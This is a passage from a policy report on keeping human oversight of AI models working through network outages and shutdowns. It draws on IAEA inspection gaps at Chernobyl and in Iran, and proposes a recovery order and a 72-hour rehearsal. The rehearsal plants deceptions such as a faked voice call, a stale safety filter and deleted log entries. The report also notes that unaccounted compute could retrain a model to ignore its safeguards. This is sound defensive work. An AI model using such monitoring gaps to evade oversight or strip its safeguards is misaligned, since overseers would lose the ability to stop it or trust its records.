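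Satellite links avoid local cables, but a government can jam them, as Iran did in January. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (2026) reports that Starlink connections in some areas lost up to 80% of their data packets at times, while users in other areas noticed little or no effect. At that rate of loss, the day's logs would take at least five and a half hours to send. A short stop order would probably still get through if the sender kept repeating it. An overseer should get permission to use a satellite terminal before a crisis, because using one during a shutdown may be a crime.

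Different links can still depend on the same service, and that dependence is easy to miss. On May 5, 2026, the registry for Germany's .de addresses began publishing invalid signatures during a routine key change. According to Ohlsen, systems around the world that check those signatures then rejected every .de name. A satellite link would not have helped an overseer whose control page had a .de name. The other end of the link also has to survive. After drone strikes in March damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, the company said at the end of April that its cloud region there still could not reliably support customers. A backup line to an archive in the same city as the data centre is therefore a poor investment in a conflict zone.

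### Separate national networks

Some governments may separate their networks permanently. CISA's *A Fragmented World*, a fictional scenario that the US cybersecurity agency wrote to prompt discussion, describes two ways to do this: building separate servers, cables and routers, which is expensive and hard to undo, or filtering traffic at the border. A filter can let an approved oversight channel through, but a physically separate network needs a special gateway or a courier.

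There are good arguments for separation. A closed network border could keep out a worm like the one from Toronto. Separation also protects a country from decisions made elsewhere. When the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June, users in every country lost the model at once, including any who relied on it to defend their systems. Komaitis (2026) opposes isolation in *Cybersecurity Will Swallow Digital Policy in the AI Age*, but concedes that governments which once exaggerated security threats may now "genuinely have something to fear".

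A national border is a crude barrier, though, because everything inside it can still be connected and an attacker can start in several countries at once. Dividing networks into small zones, as the worm's researchers recommend, would limit the worm more closely without cutting anyone off from foreign partners.

Komaitis argues that isolation weakens security over time, because attackers can use badly defended countries as bases, and countries without access to the best defensive AI become easier targets. CSIS likewise recommends agreements to share information about attacks with foreign partners. Neither measures how much protection sharing provides, and CSIS acknowledges that some existing US programmes have had mixed results. Still, a country seems unlikely to benefit from learning about an attack later than its neighbours.

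Network splits do the most damage to cross-border checks. A foreign landmark server can't time a reply from a chip it can't reach, and a foreign developer can't withdraw a model or fix its filters. A verifier would depend on the other government for every connection, and that government could cut the connection whenever an inspection became awkward.

Countries could divide their networks and still exchange the most important information, because warnings take up little data. The fingerprints of 100,000 malicious files, for example, total 3.2 megabytes, which a satellite link can send in under a second and an official can carry on a memory stick. When they restrict connections, governments could exempt a narrow channel for these warnings, as well as inspectors' visits and the sealed drives inspectors carry. They would need to agree on these exemptions while relations are good, and decide how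 long either side may close the channel before the other can demand an inspection.

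## Rebuild the record after a break and rehearse the recovery

When a connection comes back, the overseer still has to find out what happened while it was down and decide whether to trust the equipment at the other end. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, have dealt with both problems in recent years.

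The inspectors try to maintain "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of what has happened to the material since they last measured it. Cameras and other instruments provide part of the record. Seals on containers and equipment show whether anyone has opened them, though they don't keep anyone out. A seal might be a loop of wire closed by a capsule with unique marks inside, which is very hard to open and refit without leaving traces. An intact seal on a camera's housing shows that nobody opened it, but not that the camera was pointing the right way.

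### Chernobyl's instruments kept recording

In Ukraine, instruments at every nuclear power plant send data to the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna in real time. IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2022) explains that this lets the agency send inspectors less often. With fewer visits planned, a broken link is more serious.

Russian forces seized the closed Chernobyl plant, which still stores spent fuel, on February 24, 2022. The report says the IAEA lost data from the plant on February 27, but a later IAEA statement dates the loss to the start of the occupation. The agency announced the loss on March 8, according to AFP's *IAEA Says Loses Contact With Chernobyl Nuclear Data Systems* (2022). The site had no outside electricity from March 9 until about March 14. Ukraine's regulator then lost direct contact with the plant and relied on senior managers off-site.

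The Russians left on March 31. On April 26 and 27, inspectors checked the nuclear material in person, and technicians upgraded the monitoring equipment and installed a satellite link. IAEA's *Update 74* (2022) reports that by early May the agency had recovered the data from all the monitoring systems. IAEA's *Update 75* (2022) reports that live transmission was fully working again. The gap in transmission had lasted two months, but the instruments had stored their data on site.

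By visiting, the inspectors could check that the fuel was there, and the stored recordings could show whether anyone had moved it in the meantime. The agency also insisted on a visit to Zaporizhzhya, a larger plant under Russian control, where transmission stopped on May 30 and resumed on June 12. According to Modern Power Systems, the IAEA downloaded the camera images from those two weeks, but the agency said that inspectors still had to do some checks in person.

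Chernobyl's radiation sensors took longer to recover. Their network stopped on the first day of the invasion, and the agency didn't receive measurements again until June 6. Ukraine reported damage to a server and communication lines, and looters had emptied a laboratory. A plan that restores one oversight channel may therefore do nothing for another at the same site.

### Iran's recordings stopped

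In February 2021, Iran stopped carrying out its commitments under the 2015 nuclear deal, which had allowed extra monitoring. As a stopgap, it agreed with the IAEA that the monitoring equipment would keep running and inspectors would service it every three months, but the recordings would stay in Iran under the agency's seals. The sealed store of traffic records proposed for AI data centres would work similarly.

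An attack in June 2021 exposed the weakness of this arrangement. Iran blames Israel for the attack, which damaged a workshop in Karaj that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. When inspectors saw the four cameras in September, one had been destroyed and its recording unit and storage medium were missing (Bloomberg, 2021). An Iranian official said the attack had destroyed the camera's memory (Press TV, 2021), but Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, had doubts about whether the unit could have vanished in the attack (Khera, 2021). Neither side could prove its account without a second copy of the recordings.

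In June 2022, Iran asked the IAEA to remove 27 cameras and two other monitoring systems. The agency stored them under seal. From then on, nothing recorded the activities they had covered, and the agency judged the gap to be more serious in successive editions of its *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022).

| Report | Length of the gap | What the agency thought it could still do |
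|---|---|---|
| IAEA, June 2022 | Just beginning | Perhaps check Iran's declarations, if the gap lasted no more than three to four weeks |
| IAEA, September 2022 | Over 12 weeks | Try to reconstruct events, with "considerable challenges" even if all the records were complete and accurate |
| IAEA, November 2022 | Five months | Set a new baseline, slowly and with lasting uncertainty |
| IAEA, September 2025 | Over three years | Not restore continuity of knowledge about centrifuges, heavy water or uranium ore concentrate |

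The gap is hard to close because inspectors needed to know how many centrifuge parts Iran had made while the cameras were off, and nobody had a list of them. At Chernobyl, inspectors could check the spent fuel they found against a known list. In Iran, they could count the parts they were shown, but they might not be able to tell an honest total from a false one.

The IAEA lost continuity of knowledge about the uranium itself in June 2025, when Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites and the agency withdrew its inspectors. The inspectors had returned to many undamaged facilities by November, according to the IAEA (2025), but further attacks on February 28, 2026 stopped their work again. All inspections reported since then have been at the Bushehr power plant.

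The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium close to weapons grade just before the 2025 attacks. Inspectors should normally verify such material every month. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) says the agency can no longer give the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium. Satellite images show regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex where Iran had stored some of the uranium, but they can't show what the vehicles carried.

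*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran says talks on monitoring can't proceed while the US president threatens its nuclear facilities. It also worries about the confidentiality of what inspectors learn, according to *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026). The owner of an attacked data centre could raise the same objections, since a list of where its chips are would help the next attacker. An agreement on AI should therefore settle the terms of inspectors' return, and who may see their findings, before anything goes wrong.

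### Where the comparison with AI fails

After a break, inspectors can check whether any uranium or AI chips are missing by counting them. Counting doesn't work for a model, because someone may have copied its weights during the break and left the originals in place, and no later inspection of the site can rule that out.

Enrichment also leaves physical evidence. Environmental samples taken at an Iranian plant in April 2021 confirmed that some uranium had been enriched to 63%, above the planned 60%. But a chip that has trained a forbidden model looks like one that has answered harmless questions. The training used electricity and produced heat, but unless somebody measured these at the time, little may remain except files that the owner can delete or encrypt.

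The time limits don't transfer to AI either. The agency estimated three to four weeks for bridging one particular gap in Iran, which is about as long as a level 3 failure. In that time, a large data centre could do a substantial training run, and copying a model takes only minutes.

AI overseers have some advantages over nuclear inspectors. They can keep several copies of a record cheaply, so losing one storage unit need not matter as it did at Karaj. If the host objects to sending recordings abroad, the site can send only their hashes and keep a second encrypted copy under seal in another building. A verifier can also re-run some declared computing jobs from stored inputs, which a nuclear inspector can't do with past enrichment.

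### A recovery order

The steps below assume that an intruder may have been inside the system. If staff can show that only a cut cable caused the break, they can skip the second and third steps.

1. Reach a known person at the site. Use a number from the printed list and exchange single-use codes. Ask whether the model is running, who is in charge and whether anyone is in danger. Restrict the model to low-risk uses until the fourth step is complete.
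2. Switch to clean devices. These can be laptops that stayed switched off during the break, or machines rebuilt from signed software. Before wiping a suspect machine, copy its disks and, if possible, its working memory.
3. Replace the keys and passwords. Create the new ones on clean devices, since an intruder on an old device could steal them immediately. Cancel the old ones everywhere, including any left in logs and caches, like the key material that OpenAI's agents reused in July.
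4. Compare records kept by different parties. These might include the site's logs, the last log root held by an outside witness, power readings, customers' bills and the telecoms company's traffic counts.
5. Check the site in person. Count the chips, ask each one to sign a fresh random number, examine the seals, look for new cables and test the sensors with a job whose power use is known.
6. Write down what remains unknown, with dates and quantities.

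The fourth step needs the most judgement. The IAEA said it would have to confirm the "integrity, comprehensiveness and accuracy" of Iran's sealed recordings by comparing them with Iran's declarations. An AI overseer can use the log's hash chain to check integrity, entry numbers and heartbeat signals to check completeness, and an independent source such as a power meter to check accuracy.

Suppose a site with 1,000 chips was cut off for ten days, or 240,000 chip-hours. Meters show that the chips were active for 170,000 chip-hours, but the declared jobs account for 150,000, leaving 20,000 unexplained. If the measurement of active time could be wrong by 5%, or 8,500 chip-hours, the unexplained total lies between 11,500 and 28,500.

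The overseer can then work out what the missing time could have been used for. If each chip does at most $10^{15}$ operations a second, the upper figure allows

$$28{,}500 \times 3{,}600 \times 10^{15} \approx 1.0 \times 10^{23}$$

operations. This is about a thousandth of the $10^{26}$ at which California's law starts to apply, so nobody could have trained a model of that size from scratch. It may be more than enough to retrain an existing model to ignore its safeguards. The overseer should therefore check the weights on site but need not search for a secret giant model.

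The agency's reports on Iran are a good pattern for the written statement. The IAEA listed each of Iran's commitments beside the date when inspectors had last verified it. For the enrichment plant at Fordow that was June 10, 2025, and for centrifuge manufacturing it was February 2021. The agency also separates estimates from measurements, noting that inspectors had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms. An AI overseer's statement might read:

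> We had no contact with the site from 08:00 on March 4 to 08:00 on March 14. The logs are complete except for three hours on March 9. Between 11,500 and 28,500 chip-hours have no declared use. We found no sign that anyone copied the model, but nothing recorded outgoing traffic during the missing three hours, so we cannot rule it out.

The last sentence of the statement will probably never become more certain. The cautious choice for whoever receives it is to act as if someone has the weights. The developer could warn other companies what a misused copy might do and stop relying on safeguards that work only while the weights are secret. It would be a mistake to drop the doubt from later reports because nothing bad has happened yet.

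### Rehearse 72 hours without the usual tools

Financial regulators have run comparable exercises. In 2024, the European Central Bank tested 109 banks against an imagined attack that got past every defence and damaged the databases of their core systems. All of them answered a questionnaire, and 28 also had to carry out an actual recovery. The central bank found that banks generally had recovery plans but needed to get better at, among other things, meeting their own recovery targets and assessing how much they depended on suppliers.

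In November 2013, an older British exercise, Waking Shark II, took banks and market operators through three simulated days of cyberattacks. The main lessons were about communication. The organisers recommended that the industry consider choosing one body to coordinate messages during an attack, and reminded firms to report major incidents to regulators quickly.

An AI overseer should start with a discussion, which takes little effort and can reveal that nobody knows whom to call. It should then do a practical rehearsal, because a discussion can't show whether a backup will load or a satellite phone is charged. Neither financial exercise tested the oversight of AI, and the European results don't include recovery times that an overseer could adopt as targets.

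The rehearsal proposed here lasts 72 hours, the same as the period without contact in level 3. Staff lose the login service, email and the main cloud provider, along with anything that depends on them. They work on a practice copy of the oversight system, connected to a test model, because cutting off the real one would leave its users unprotected. A separate team keeps watching the real model, and anyone can end the rehearsal with an agreed code word.

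| Hour | What the organisers do | What staff have to manage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut off the three services at night, without announcing the time | Notice the loss and start the fallback plan |
| 3 | Make the test model appear to change settings on a hospital system | Reach someone who can stop it |
| 20 | Telephone in an imitation of a manager's voice to say the danger is over | Ask for a code |
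| 40 | Deliver two drives by courier, one with an outdated safety filter | Reject the old version |
| 60 | Delete 100 entries from the practice log and alter one | Find the changes during recovery |
| 72 | Restore the connection | Follow the recovery order |

Three days is long enough to force several shift changes, when information is easily lost. It also tests whether there are enough trained people. At Chernobyl, the staff on duty when the soldiers arrived couldn't go home for nearly four weeks.

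The rehearsal should continue after the connection returns, because recovery is the hardest part to improvise. Sending three days of logs should take only a few hours, but comparing the records and visiting the site will take longer. The organisers should therefore set aside at least another two days.

Before the rehearsal, the organisers should warn the regulator, the police and any hospital named in the scenario. Otherwise a realistic message could set off a real emergency response.

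### Measure the result

Four measures cover most of what an overseer needs to know. The suggested targets are based on the impact tolerances set earlier for each channel.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | From the loss of service until a person records it | 15 minutes |
| Time to reach someone able to stop the model | From the first sign of danger until that person answers and gives a valid code | 30 minutes, leaving 30 more to stop the model |
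| Share of logs recovered | Planted requests found in the recovered logs, divided by the number planted | At least 99.9%, with every deliberate deletion detected |
| False alarms | Alarms a day with neither a planted nor a real cause | Few enough for staff to investigate every one |

When measuring how long it takes to reach someone, the slowest call matters more than the typical one. If five calls at different hours take 4, 6, 7, 9 and 95 minutes, the median is only seven minutes, but the slowest call exceeds the hour allowed for suspending a model, and a real emergency could come at that time of night.

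The organisers need an independent count to measure the share of log entries recovered, because a log with missing entries may not show how many there should have been. They can send 1,000 known requests to the test model over the three days and look for them in the log afterwards. If they find all 1,000, they can be 95% confident that the system loses fewer than about 0.3% of entries, provided losses are random. They would need to send about 3,000 requests and find them all to show with the same confidence that the system meets the 99.9% target. An intruder deletes entries selectively, so the organisers also remove 100 entries of their own choosing.

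False alarms usually trade off against speed. Suppose each of 1,000 servers sends a heartbeat every minute and 1% of the messages go missing at random. If a single missed message sets off an alarm, staff get

$$1{,}000 \times 1{,}440 \times 0.01 = 14{,}400$$

false alarms a day and will soon ignore them. If the system waits for three missed messages in a row, the number falls to about 1.4 a day, at a cost of two minutes' delay. Organisers should always report false alarms together with the share of planted events that staff caught, since a detector that is switched off has no false alarms at all.

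A single successful rehearsal is weak evidence that recovery will work. Even if staff reach the right person in time in all ten drills, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 26%, because a system that fails that often would still pass all ten about 5% of the time. A full 72-hour rehearsal may be practical only once a year, but a surprise phone call takes little effort. An overseer who makes one every week would have about 50 results by the end of the year. If all of them were successful, the plausible failure rate would, by the same calculation, be at most about 6%.
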